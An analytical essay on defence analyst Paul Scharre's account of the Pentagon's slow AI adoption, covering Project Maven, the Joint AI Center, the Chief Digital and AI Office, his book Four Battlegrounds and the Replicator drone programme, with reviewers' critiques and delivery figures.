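# Paul Scharre on the Pentagon's Adoption of AI: the Joint AI Center, the Chief Digital and AI Office and Replicator

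## 2018–2024: the Pentagon builds central offices for AI

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst and executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on military affairs. He writes about how armed forces adopt artificial intelligence. Scharre (2026) blamed the US military's slow adoption mostly on its institutions, citing bureaucracy, the purchasing process and military cultures that resist change. In Iraq in 2007, his Army Ranger unit came across a roadside bomb. He expected a technician in a heavy suit, but a small robot rolled out. He told TIME that "the light bulb went on in my head." He later joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, and moved to CNAS in 2013.

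CNAS takes money from donors and commits to naming all of them on its website every year, according to the independence policy appended to Scharre's congressional testimony, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023). Jack Shanahan, the general who founded the Pentagon's first department-wide AI office, is now an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, according to its *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026). His and Scharre's shared affiliation is relevant when the two men agree.

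Shanahan's office was the Joint AI Center (JAIC), which opened in 2018. In 2022 the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) absorbed it. Both had to spread AI through an organisation of about three million people while working within a purchasing system the Pentagon had built around ships, aircraft and vehicles.

### How the Pentagon buys things

In Pentagon usage, "acquisition" means the whole process of deciding what the forces need, funding it, testing it and buying it. At a March 2023 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Science, Technology, and Innovation at the Department of Defense* (2024), William LaPlante, then head of acquisition, compared the process to building a house. The family has to agree on what it wants, the money has to be in the right place in the right year, and a builder has to be under contract. LaPlante said that usually nobody in the Pentagon below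 the deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command, controls all three.

At the same hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, followed one product through the system. In 2007 ground troops received a small batch of a commercial device that protected them from roadside bombs. It worked, and the services then set about buying it properly:

1. **Requirement.** The armed services had to state formally what they needed. This took six years.
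2. **Budget.** They had to win a place for it in the department's spending plan and then in the law. This took five.
3. **Prototype.** The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the office that brings in commercial technology, built and tested a version that met the requirement. This took two.
4. **Production contract.** The department negotiated a separate contract to make the thing in quantity. This took three more, and the first units went out in late 2022 and early 2023.

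Gallagher picked the case to make a point, though he called it the norm. Scharre's testimony cites a broader finding from the Government Accountability Office that major programmes take an average of 11 years from their start to a first usable capability. Those programmes are mostly big weapons, so they compare only loosely with a commercial device, but the figure suggests that Gallagher's example was not unusual.

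The budget step is slow by design. Robert McNamara set up the present system in 1961, and a cycle typically begins more than two years before the department expects to spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Congress often makes it slower. When it passes no budget on time, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes spending at the previous year's amounts and purposes. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, reckon that by 2023 the Pentagon had spent nearly five of the years since 2011 under such laws. (Kathleen Hicks was deputy secretary from 2021 to 2025 and Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter, so theirs is an insiders' account.)

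Many products fail between the third step and the fourth. A company has a working prototype and a satisfied test unit, but no budget line or production contract, and it may have to survive for years without income. People in the trade call this gap the valley of death. The department's science and technology strategy, according to a House Armed Services Committee document, lists three such gaps: from laboratory to prototype, prototype to product, and product to large-scale use. Hicks and Sherman considered the move from prototype to scaled production the most troublesome.

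Small firms often cannot wait out the valley of death as large ones can, and they face paperwork well before they reach it. In a 2023 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, Scharre described a machine-learning startup that recognised objects in radar images. One of its first hires had to be a compliance officer. Its owners eventually sold it to General Dynamics, which had the staff to handle the rules.

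These problems affect software most. Radha Plumb, the CDAO's second chief, explained why in *A Blueprint for Digital Transformation at the Department of Defense* (Plumb, 2025), an article she wrote as she was leaving the post. The process is designed for buying fairly fixed products that can be specified in advance, planned for over years and then maintained for decades, whereas developers release software early and change it constantly. A programme office that wants an AI model in a given year must start requesting the money two years earlier, when that model probably does not exist. Once it has the model, it still needs an "authority to operate", the permission to connect software to a military network, which can take months or years. The department created a separate purchasing route for software in 2020, but Plumb wrote that applying it at scale remained hard, especially in older programmes.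 Breaking Defense reported the same concern about the two-year budget lead in March 2024, when a reform commission published its recommendations.

### Project Maven and Google

The JAIC grew out of an attempt to get round this system. In the years after 2015 Shanahan was a senior official in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and analysts could not get through all the military's drone video even by watching screens for twelve hours at a time. He told ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank, that the military's research laboratories did excellent work on AI but had nothing he could field within a year. Companies had AI that he could field that quickly, so in April 2017 the deputy secretary, Robert Work, formally set up Project Maven to adapt commercial image recognition to the footage.

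Maven began with no money but soon had several tens of millions of dollars. Within four months it had four startups under contract, and Google followed two months later. Shanahan told ITIF that the first algorithm reached combat operations within six months of the project's start. He also called it crude and brittle. Much of the labour went into data. Staff drove pickup trucks from site to site to collect video tapes, and ten hours of a twelve-hour flight might show only clouds or empty ground. The algorithms also failed on things that were not in their training data. Steve Blank, who taught a Stanford course on technology and war in 2020, paraphrased Shanahan's example from Afghanistan, where the software could not interpret footage of women in full-length burkas. The team retrained the algorithms on the new footage and released improved versions, in some cases about every two weeks, which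 was too often for a two-year budget cycle to plan each release.

In April 2018, The New York Times (2018) reported that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". Several resigned. Management resisted at first but then chose not to renew the contract, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google said it would continue working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, according to BloombergQuint's *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn’t Here Yet*.

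In June 2018 Scharre told Bloomberg (2018) that Maven helped people make sense of drone imagery, and that drones spend most of their time watching rather than striking. This is a fair description of the software, but it does not quite answer the letter, whose signatories objected to the work the software supported. Scharre said that watching included following people and mapping terrorist networks, and within two years Shanahan's next office was looking at targeting.

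Pentagon leaders feared that other companies would leave after Google did. By 2023 Scharre thought they had been wrong. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that military leaders had "panicked", but that many new defence startups had since appeared and every major technology company, including Google, was working with the armed forces. Shanahan had similarly said that none of the startups on Maven had been reluctant. Google's later conduct supports them both. By May 2026 the company had a new Pentagon AI contract, and Nolan found that employees who opposed it appeared to have little leverage.

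### The Joint AI Center

Maven served only intelligence. Congress and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, pressed the Pentagon to take the same approach to the rest of its work, and in 2018 the department created the JAIC under its chief information officer. Shanahan, the first director, joked to Blank's class that the founding memo gave him no people, no money and no offices. He ran the centre until he retired in the summer of 2020. Nand Mulchandani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whom Shanahan had hired as chief technology officer, then served as acting director for a long period.

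The centre started with work in which a mistake would not kill anyone. When it was just over a year old, Shanahan told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that its projects were predicting when parts of the H-60 helicopter would fail, helping with wildfires and floods, detecting suspicious network activity, information operations and office automation. Warfighting came next, including operations-centre workflows, ground reconnaissance and targeting. By late 2020 Mulchandani counted 32 products in six fields.

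Both men thought the products mattered less than a shared platform called the Joint Common Foundation. It was meant to let developers anywhere in the department log in and find data, programming tools, testing tools and security clearances for software already in place, so they would not have to assemble them for each project. The platform was supposed to use cloud computing from JEDI, a large contract that the Pentagon scrapped after years of lawsuits.

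Neither director claimed the centre could transform the department by itself. In 2020 it had about 200 people, including contractors, or roughly one for every 15,000 people in the department. Shanahan said a staff that small probably would not change how the Pentagon did AI. He said the JAIC had to make products everyone else could take off the shelf, or it would be an interesting organisation that lasted a few years and went away. Mulchandani compared building one product at a time to using a peashooter against a tank. The centre still lacked its own authority to award contracts, which Congress was expected to grant.

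Some of the Joint AI Center's obstacles lay entirely outside it. Shanahan told the Combating Terrorism Center that he was competing for scarce talent and needed stable funding, and that other parts of the department held the data he needed, often in poor condition and under unclear ownership. AI could spread only as fast as the networks and cloud services it ran on, which also belonged to others. He praised the support he had from Congress and the department's leaders, so a lack of goodwill at the top does not seem to have been the problem.

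### The Chief Digital and AI Office

Hicks began with the department's scattered data. In May 2021 she issued orders, which the department called data decrees, to make it visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. A few months later she sent small teams of centrally paid specialists to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region or field, to help with their most pressing data and AI projects.

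That December she established the CDAO. It combined the JAIC with the chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service (an in-house software team), the analytics platform Advana and the Maven teams, and it was fully operational by June 2022, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Building a DoD Data Economy* of January 2024. Hicks and Sherman say little about the reason for the merger beyond calling the new office an industry best practice adapted to the Pentagon. But they describe usable data as a precondition for any serious adoption of AI, and judging by Shanahan's experience, the reasoning was probably that an AI office can't make much progress if it has to plead for data.

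The Board credited the CDAO with increasing Advana's registered users from 40,000 to 111,000. It also credited the office with placing data teams in the combatant commands, running a series of exercises to test AI in the field, starting a task force on generative AI and publishing a toolkit for responsible use. These are mostly measures of activity, though, and registered users don't necessarily use Advana often.

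The Board's criticism was harsher than the list suggests. Over 90 days its members had spoken to almost 100 data leaders across the department, many of them anonymously. They concluded that unfocused implementation had made the data decrees hard to scale, and that the CDAO was "beset with challenges". Its chief needed consistent resources and clear goals, and needed to be "physically present". Maven's staff had collected tapes by pickup truck in 2017, and the Board found in 2024 that the US Postal Service was still, in some situations, the fastest and most reliable way to move large amounts of data. The Board also saw that orders from the top might not be enough, because contractors often lose revenue when they open their systems and the department's contracts seldom reward them for sharing data. It asked Congress to write data rights into every such agreement, which the CDAO could not do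 by decree.

Money was another limit. For fiscal year 2025 the office requested about $650 million for research, development and testing, in a department that spends more than $800 billion a year. In July 2024, during CSIS's public conversation *AI Transformation at the DOD*, the think tank's Gregory Allen asked whether this could pay for development infrastructure and data labelling across the whole Pentagon. Plumb called it seed money. The office would build the tools for one use, autonomous systems, show that they worked, and then share the cost of expansion with the armed services. One tool, SUNet, already let companies try their software on military data in a controlled setting. Allen remembered this as very hard to arrange when he worked in the department.

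The CDAO made more visible progress on contracts. Its Tradewinds marketplace gave officials a simpler way to choose among competing products. In May 2024 the CDAO added Open DAGIR, a set of rules for buying applications separately from the data systems beneath them. Plumb compared the Pentagon's old habit to buying a whole new phone for each new app. Under the new rules, a small firm could test a prototype with real users and, if enough of them wanted it, move to a department-wide licence. One translation company had been selling to scattered offices, at the last minute and at high prices, until the CDAO put it on a single contract that any part of the department could use. This got the company across the "valley of death", but one case is little evidence of how many other firms could do the same.

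Scharre did not mention the JAIC or the CDAO by name in his 2023 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations or in his testimony that October. In January 2025 Plumb, the CDAO's chief, wrote that the Pentagon had still not fielded AI at scale, and blamed purchasing rules made for hardware, proprietary systems that could not exchange data, and officials who considered the risks of adopting a new tool but not of going without it.

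## 2023: "Four Battlegrounds" blames institutions, not technology

Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2023, about eight months after the CDAO became fully operational. The battlegrounds are data, computing power, talent and institutions, and Scharre thinks the countries that lead in them will lead in AI. A summary of the book by the think tank CNAS, also titled *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), calls institutions "maybe the most critical" of the four.

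Scharre uses "institutions" to mean the organisations that turn data, chips and skilled people into something useful. The war scholar Anthony King instead glossed the word as "tech companies" in his review, *AI At War* (King, 2023). Divya Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, took it to mean military institutions above all in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (Siddarth, 2023). Her reading is closer to Scharre's interviews, where he talks mostly about the Pentagon.

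### The argument

Scharre made the case in his own words to the Council on Foreign Relations in 2023 and to the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, in 2024. It runs roughly like this:

1. Commercial companies develop AI, and China has such companies too, so the US military can't keep the technology to itself as it once kept stealth.
2. When rivals can all get a technology, the advantage goes to whoever finds the best ways of using it.
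3. Organisations have to find those uses and spread them through the force.
4. The US military's position in AI therefore depends mostly on how well its own organisations adapt.

Scharre's claim about commercial companies rests on a long decline in the Pentagon's share of research spending. He told the Carnegie Council that in 1960 the Pentagon accounted for 36% of the world's spending on research and development. It could decide that rockets mattered and drive their development. Its share is now about 3%, and it has to bring AI in from outside through a purchasing system built for technology that flowed out of the Pentagon.

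Scharre's views on computer chips partly conflict with his emphasis on institutions. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States had a "commanding lead" in computing hardware, and that China could not compete in the most advanced AI without the chips that American export controls deny it. If the controls work, rivals will not have the same technology, at least for the most advanced AI. In *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger Peter McCluskey expected the chip restrictions to matter more within three to five years than which military adopted AI faster. Scharre partly addressed this conflict when he told the Carnegie Council that hardware controls affect only systems that need enormous computing power and leave 99% of applications alone. His examples were cars and watches, but the controls probably don't affect object-recognition software for a cheap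 drone either. He kept to this view in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), writing that the United States will have no advantage in drones or AI like the one it once had in stealth.

Scharre uses carrier aviation to argue that how a military uses a technology matters more than whether it has it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Americans invented the aeroplane, but that this gave the United States no meaningful advantage by the Second World War, because every great power had aircraft and was experimenting with them. The United States and Japan worked out how to fight from aircraft carriers. Britain had access to the same technology but fell behind, which Scharre blamed on "bureaucratic and cultural squabbles" inside its military.

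The comparison is useful because it holds the technology roughly constant, but it can't rule out other causes, since the three navies also had different budgets and likely enemies. It is also a lesson only about adoption. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations, notes in *The More Dismal Science* (2024) that countries which reorganised successfully around aircraft did not always win their wars. Japan is an obvious example.

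### The barriers

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that Microsoft, Google and Amazon can absorb them, but that the radar-imaging startup ended up selling itself to General Dynamics. He considered the sale a loss for the Pentagon too, because it made the market less competitive. He didn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story, but it fits what officials such as Plumb have said about the purchasing system.

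Frank Hoffman, a researcher at the Pentagon's National Defense University, endorsed this part of the book almost without reservation. In *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot* (Hoffman, 2023), he called acquisition bureaucracy and red tape the most significant hurdle to adopting AI, ahead of computing power or new algorithms. He also mentioned that officials wrote the rules to reduce risk and prevent fraud. Anyone who wants to remove the rules has to explain what would serve those purposes instead.

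The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a plan for a single cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, shows that size doesn't always help. The JAIC was counting on it for its shared development platform. According to McCluskey, who considered JEDI Scharre's leading example of dysfunction, the Pentagon proposed it in 2017 and cancelled it in 2021. One camp wanted Amazon to win the contract and could block an award to anyone else, while an opposing camp could block an award to Amazon. The companies could afford years of litigation, but the delay hurt the Pentagon because its AI developers needed the cloud in the meantime. King credited JEDI with having "reformed the acquisition system for tech" after early difficulties, but that is hard to reconcile with its cancellation.

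Another obstacle is the culture of the armed services. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that naval aviators had been "unfortunately very effective in strangling the development of drones" in the US Navy, but he named no programme or decision to support this serious charge. A similar case in the Army is better documented. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), drawing partly on experience as an Army aviation officer, writes that the Army first paired crewed helicopters with drones in Iraq in 2006 and then made little progress with the idea for two decades. Steckler attributes this to culture.

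Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the best independent estimates put AI at about 1% of the US military budget, and concluded that it was "not a priority in practice". He thought inertia drove the budget more than strategy did, since ships and aircraft tie up money for decades. But he also said it was still unclear what the game-changing military use of AI would be, a reason that has little to do with bureaucracy. If nobody knows what to buy, faster purchasing won't help much, although more experiments might.

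### A dogfight and a cardboard box

Scharre's most striking evidence of what the military could gain from AI comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams, from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin, spent less than a year training programs to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. In the final round, in August 2020, the programs fought one another over three days. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality simulator.

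The program won every fight, but Scharre and DARPA disagree about how many there were. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the score as 5–0. So do Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Scharre gave the score as 15–0 on the podcast and in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), an article adapted from the book. He doesn't explain the higher number in either place. Five is the figure to use, but the correction doesn't affect his argument, which is about how the program won.

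Heron's software fired in the fraction of a second when the two aircraft were racing straight at each other. Pilots call these forward-quarter gunshots, and the military bans them in training because of the risk of collision. The software learned the tactic without Heron's engineers programming it. Scharre took this as a sign that AI might create new ways of fighting as well as improve old ones, and he argued that militaries should spend more on prototypes, experiments and wargames to find them.

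This kind of tactic looks better in a simulator, where a collision kills nobody. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the AI had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment", and the next step was to test algorithms on real aircraft and measure whether pilots trusted them. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the larger programme was meant to keep a pilot in the cockpit as a mission commander, directing a team of drones while the software handled the close manoeuvring. Even so, according to the Center for Public Integrity, DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, said in a speech opening the competition that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use.

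Scharre also acknowledges the technology's limits. In *AI’s Inhuman Advantage* he describes OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the computer game Dota 2 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. The model struggled with even modest changes to the game, so OpenAI's researchers had to rework it by hand whenever the developer added a character or changed a map. This weakness matters in war because an enemy will deliberately change the conditions.

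The book's best-known example comes from Phil Root of DARPA, who told Scharre about a robot sentry that its developers were training to detect people. A squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch it without being spotted. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up giggling under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. All eight got through. The system had learned to recognise people from footage of them walking normally, and none of the Marines looked like that.

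In *A Review of Four Battlegrounds, Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Levenson, a criminologist who works in community security, concluded from such cases that insurgents and drug cartels could defeat expensive AI defences with cheap tricks. He also complained that Scharre raises many good points like this one without developing them.

Scharre wants the Pentagon to buy faster and to keep its standards for what it puts into use. Hoffman thought the book's clearest message was that fear of falling behind other countries should not change how much risk the United States accepts when it weighs fielding new systems against making sure they are reliable. These aims conflict if testing has to be slow. But the robot's test with the Marines took a week and required only some cardboard, and it exposed a flaw that a longer test with cooperative walkers would have missed. Steckler,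 who cites the same episode, similarly argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing by paying for better test environments and for teams that try to break the systems, and should not gut it for the sake of speed.

### What the reviewers made of it

McCluskey found no flaws in Scharre's knowledge of the US military but was more pessimistic than Scharre. A race with China to adopt AI presumes a moderately competent American effort, and McCluskey thought the military might not be functional enough to adopt much new technology at all. His examples were JEDI and the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to reach even partial deployment. He was about 95% sure that the book would fail to instil the right sense of urgency.

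That inference relies on two of the Pentagon's largest programmes. King read the same book and saw reform under way. Project Maven gave companies 90 days to show that their work was useful and dropped those that failed. DIU could award a contract in 26 days, and in its first five years it signed up 120 companies from outside the usual defence industry. So the Pentagon can adopt commercial technology quickly when a small team has senior leaders' backing. It is less clear whether it can do so routinely, and the experience of the JAIC and the CDAO supports McCluskey more than King.

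Scharre presented the book at a 2024 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues explain in *Introduction* that they invited him because they see economic and military power as interconnected. At the conference, the economist Daniel Gross raised a different problem. In *Comment on Scharre*, he likened the four battlegrounds to a theory of business strategy in which a firm's resources are the main source of its advantage. Critics of that theory reply that a firm also has to make its resources work together. Scharre could fairly answer that this is what he means by institutions. But faster purchasing would not have solved the problem in Gross's examples. The Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme tried to link many vehicles, sensors and weapons into one system, and both collapsed because of their complexity.

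Gross also suspected that people were looking for the AI revolution in the wrong place. In the 1980s DARPA funded a program for planning how to move supplies and troops. The military used it in the Gulf War, and by one claim the savings matched everything DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous thirty years. AI may be useful in maintenance, recruitment and supply sooner than in drone swarms, so the JAIC's decision to start with helicopter maintenance looks sensible.

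Two other critics thought Scharre's frame left out politics. Lindsay called the idea that better AI inputs produce more military power "plausible but incomplete", because the outcome of a war also depends on what each side is willing to suffer, and he pointed to American defeats by weaker opponents. Siddarth agreed with Scharre about the military's convoluted procurement process but wanted more on how democracies should govern AI and give the public a say in its use. Their objections are relevant to how much the Pentagon would gain by adopting AI faster, but not to Scharre's explanation of why it is slow.

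The claim that technology is not to blame is the part of Scharre's thesis most open to challenge. Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups and begins with technical problems, since the others hardly matter until a system works. The best object-detection models perform roughly 30% worse on the small processors a drone can carry than in the laboratory. Models that can reason about what they see are far too slow for the battlefield. Software that runs in a headquarters avoids most of these limits, so Scharre's diagnosis fits intelligence analysis and planning better than autonomous drones. Others still hold the stronger version of the thesis, including Ruzic (2026), who describes the American gap in adapting to military AI as "institutional, not technological" in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the Army War College.

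If organisations are the main obstacle, it may take a shock to change them. Gross points out that Germany led in military technology when the Second World War began and the United States led when it ended. He suspects that military adoption of AI may also require a crisis that makes governments spend freely and tolerate failure. The United States caught up using science, talent and factories that already existed, so he advises building up Scharre's four resources now. Steckler is less confident that there would be time to adapt. Substitutes don't yet exist for the Chinese components needed to mass-produce autonomous drones, and the forces would have to rewrite their doctrine and training while fighting.

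## 2023–2026: Scharre's testimony on Replicator and what the programme delivered

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, told an industry conference in Washington that the Pentagon would field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Attritable systems are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She also wanted the Pentagon to work at wartime speed in peacetime, and she called the effort Replicator partly because she meant the department to repeat the method on other problems.

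### A programme without an office

Hicks gave the details in a second speech on 6 September. Replicator would create no new bureaucracy and request no new money in fiscal year 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). It would use budget lines and legal powers the Pentagon already had. A small team had been developing the idea since June under the name "The Thing". Hicks and Sherman write that the team kept it quiet because Hicks had seen colleagues water down other leaders' plans. She announced the goal before anyone had chosen any systems.

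The armed services would do the buying. Senate appropriators had signalled that summer that they preferred this. Hicks also had in mind the central task force that Robert Gates, defense secretary during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, had used to push through surveillance equipment. It got results but changed little in the services' own purchasing offices. DIU would therefore coordinate, under a quarterly steering group chaired by Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Aditi Kumar, then DIU's principal deputy director, later defended this choice at the Brookings event *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). She said that if DIU had done more of the work alone, nobody could have repeated it and the culture would have stayed the same.

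Replicator saved time mainly by running approvals in parallel. Normally a regional command states a need, then the Joint Staff and a service confirm it in turn by memo. Getting from a stated need to a chosen system can take one to two years. Under Replicator the same officials joined a secure call and decided together, while other teams checked factory capacity, existing contracts and possible funding. Hicks approved the first batch of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her speech.

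### Scharre before Congress

Scharre testified on 19 October 2023, when almost nobody outside the Pentagon knew what Replicator would buy. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the hearing, complained that Congress and industry still had no details, according to the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Can It Work?* (2024).

Scharre called the programme necessary. For decades each generation of American ships and aircraft had cost more per unit, so the military had bought fewer and the force had shrunk. Its ships and aircraft were individually capable, but there were too few of them for a war with China. Cheap uncrewed systems could add numbers alongside the carriers and stealth bombers, which he still thought the military needed.

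His evidence came from Ukraine. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, had estimated that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, but it kept replacing them with cheap commercial models. Russia's Orlan-10 drone cost around $100,000, and Ukrainian troops often let it fly because shooting it down would use up a scarce missile. This shows that cheap drones can be worth having even when few survive, but it is weaker evidence about the Pacific, where distances are far greater. Scharre made that distinction himself in written answers after the hearing, saying that the short range of small infantry drones would limit their use in a war with China and that Taiwan should prioritise mines and anti-ship missiles over them.

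He expected trouble in three areas:

- **Cost.** The purchasing system's instinct is to add requirements and make equipment harder to destroy. Both raise the price until the military can no longer buy in quantity.
- **Speed.** Replicator had two years at most, against the 11-year average for major programmes.
- **Scale.** DIU had brought in commercial technology within weeks or months, but mostly as small, one-off projects. Bigger contracts also attract lawsuits from losing bidders, as JEDI had.

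Scharre thought Replicator could still succeed despite this. The Pentagon had moved fast in Iraq and Afghanistan, notably in buying armoured vehicles that protected troops from roadside bombs. But each time, the defense secretary had stepped in personally to get round the normal process. He thought Replicator would need similar attention from the Pentagon's leaders, and support from Congress.

Scharre's answers to members' questions were more modest than his prepared case. Seth Moulton asked when Replicator would match what Ukraine could do. "Certainly not on any timeline that we're currently on", Scharre replied, because Ukraine was regularly fielding tens of thousands of drones and Replicator did not aim for that many. He also warned that drones made in America still depended on Chinese parts, since a drone is in many ways a flying smartphone. In his written answers, he said success might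 mean "good enough" systems that the military replaces after a few years, which he thought would make both the Pentagon and some members of Congress uncomfortable.

### The doubters

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought Replicator was "aiming at the wrong problem". He argued that China, fighting close to home, could put out targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them, so the United States would lose by trying to match China's numbers. Clark wanted drones that let commanders try unexpected tactics. That would take software to link different makes of drone, and he doubted the military services would manage to integrate them.

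Hicks and Sherman deny that Hicks ever thought numbers alone would be enough. Scharre told the hearing that working out how to use a new technology was among the hardest parts, and he wanted soldiers and developers to work closely together. His views were therefore closer to Clark's than Clark's opening statement suggests. The Pentagon later moved some way towards Clark's position. It hired seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for commanding mixed groups of drones, and Kumar said at Brookings that thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to orchestrate them all.

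William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, liked the idea but thought the odds were "pretty much stacked against success". He said it took almost eight years to get a programme approved and funded before Scharre's 11 years began. He thought Replicator would fail unless its managers worked outside the normal rules, using the faster contracting powers Congress had already granted. Greenwalt said the Pentagon could not fully test thousands of drones within two years, but Clark said it could if simulations replaced some of the live trials.

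Gallagher worried about what the drones would displace. He would have picked long-range missiles if the defense secretary could push only one thing through the bureaucracy in 18 months. Clark was willing to give up a few missiles to get the drones started, but Scharre was not. He said the Pentagon too often took money from munitions budgets when it needed cash, and suggested cutting ground forces and older short-range aircraft instead. Hicks later assured Gallagher that she would not take money from critical munitions.

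### The money

Replicator's first phase was to cost about $1 billion over fiscal years 2024 and 2025. That is roughly $500 million a year, or about 0.06% of the Defense Department's annual spending of more than $800 billion. Hicks and Sherman's paper gives the cost as "about 0.5 percent of the Defense budget", a figure it attributes to Hicks. That would be more than $4 billion a year, which is at least eight times too high. A misplaced decimal point may explain the error.

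Even this small sum was hard to obtain. Hicks had planned to work within the regular budget process, but Congress passed the 2024 defence budget in March 2024, six months late. In the meantime the Pentagon asked to reprogramme, or move, $300 million that Congress had approved for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists this request and says the Pentagon "additionally" secured $200 million in the 2024 budget. Hicks and Sherman say instead that the appropriators took back the money named in the request and put it into the 2024 law. If they are right, adding the two figures would count some of the money twice. They also say the published amount, "more than" $200 million, was deliberately lower than the true one.

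The Pentagon's request for the next year, $500 million for 2025, fared worse. Congress passed no regular defence budget and, for the first time, left the department under a continuing resolution for the whole year. In July 2025, less than two months before the deadline, a separate spending law included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems.

Congress therefore met Scharre's condition only in part. Members of both parties liked Replicator, and the Senate appropriators found a quick way to fund its first batch, but the programme depended on a budget process that Congress could not keep running. Kumar, however, said at Brookings that neither budgets nor legal powers were the main constraint. In her view, Hicks saw the problem as cultural.

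### How many drones arrived

The first systems reached troops in May 2024, about nine months after the announcement. This is consistent with Scharre's 11-year average, because some of the products Hicks had chosen already existed. One was the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target. Ukraine was already using it, and Kumar recalled that the factory was still making it in single digits. Ordering more of an existing product was the sort of compromise Scharre had recommended.

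In August 2024 Hicks said the programme was on track to deliver multiple thousands of systems in multiple domains, according to the Department of Defense. She repeated this in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. At the Brookings event in August 2025, T.S. Allen, who had directed Replicator's first phase at DIU until early that summer, said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left. Thousands more were on contract and still being built. Allen counted this as "mission accomplished".

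In a January 2024 conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z, Hicks said her first measure of success would be whether the programme met its goal of thousands of systems, across several domains, on time. Contracts alone don't meet that standard. If the programme was on track in January 2025, most of the deliveries must have been due in its final months. Factories often do deliver on that pattern, but outsiders can't check because the production schedule is secret.

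Independent counts are hard to find. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025, but its source was one former official at the Brookings event. Responsible Statecraft, published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, then cited the Congressional Research Service. Both reports therefore rest on the same count, which dates from early summer, before the deadline.

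DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) attributes the figure of "hundreds" to several current and former officials, but names only Allen as a source for it. The Pentagon refused to give the outlet any numbers. The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people, including officials and executives who had worked on Replicator, and concluded that the programme had probably fielded only hundreds by the deadline. The exact number is classified, and some contractors said the Pentagon had never told them the target.

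Hicks and Sherman wrote in June 2026 that they could not say whether industry had delivered enough by the end of August 2025. They have an interest in the answer, since Hicks ran the programme and Sherman helped write the speech that launched it. But they were out of the Pentagon for the programme's last seven months, so their uncertainty is believable. Replicator still probably missed its target. Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, had told Congress in June 2025 only that it had made "enormous strides toward" fielding thousands. If the administration had reached the goal two months later, it would have had good reason to announce it, unless it preferred not to praise its predecessor.

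### Why it fell short

Several explanations sources gave The Washington Times match Scharre's warnings. Some people in industry said the purchasing system could not get from contract to delivery in the time allowed, despite DIU's efforts. One former official said the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took over. Another said the services bought fewer drones during the handover and DIU had to make up for it with its own purchases. Doug Beck, who had led DIU since 2023, resigned in August 2025, and the steering group appears to have lost its role. Scharre had said Replicator would need sustained attention from senior leaders, and it seems to have lost much of that attention just as production should have been speeding up.

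Other explanations have less to do with bureaucracy. Some sources blamed DIU for favouring young companies whose products were still prototypes. Kumar largely accepted that description but defended the choice, saying the Pentagon bet on novel systems to widen its supplier base, knowing that some would not reach large numbers in two years. Wildfires and high winds in Southern California also disrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade.

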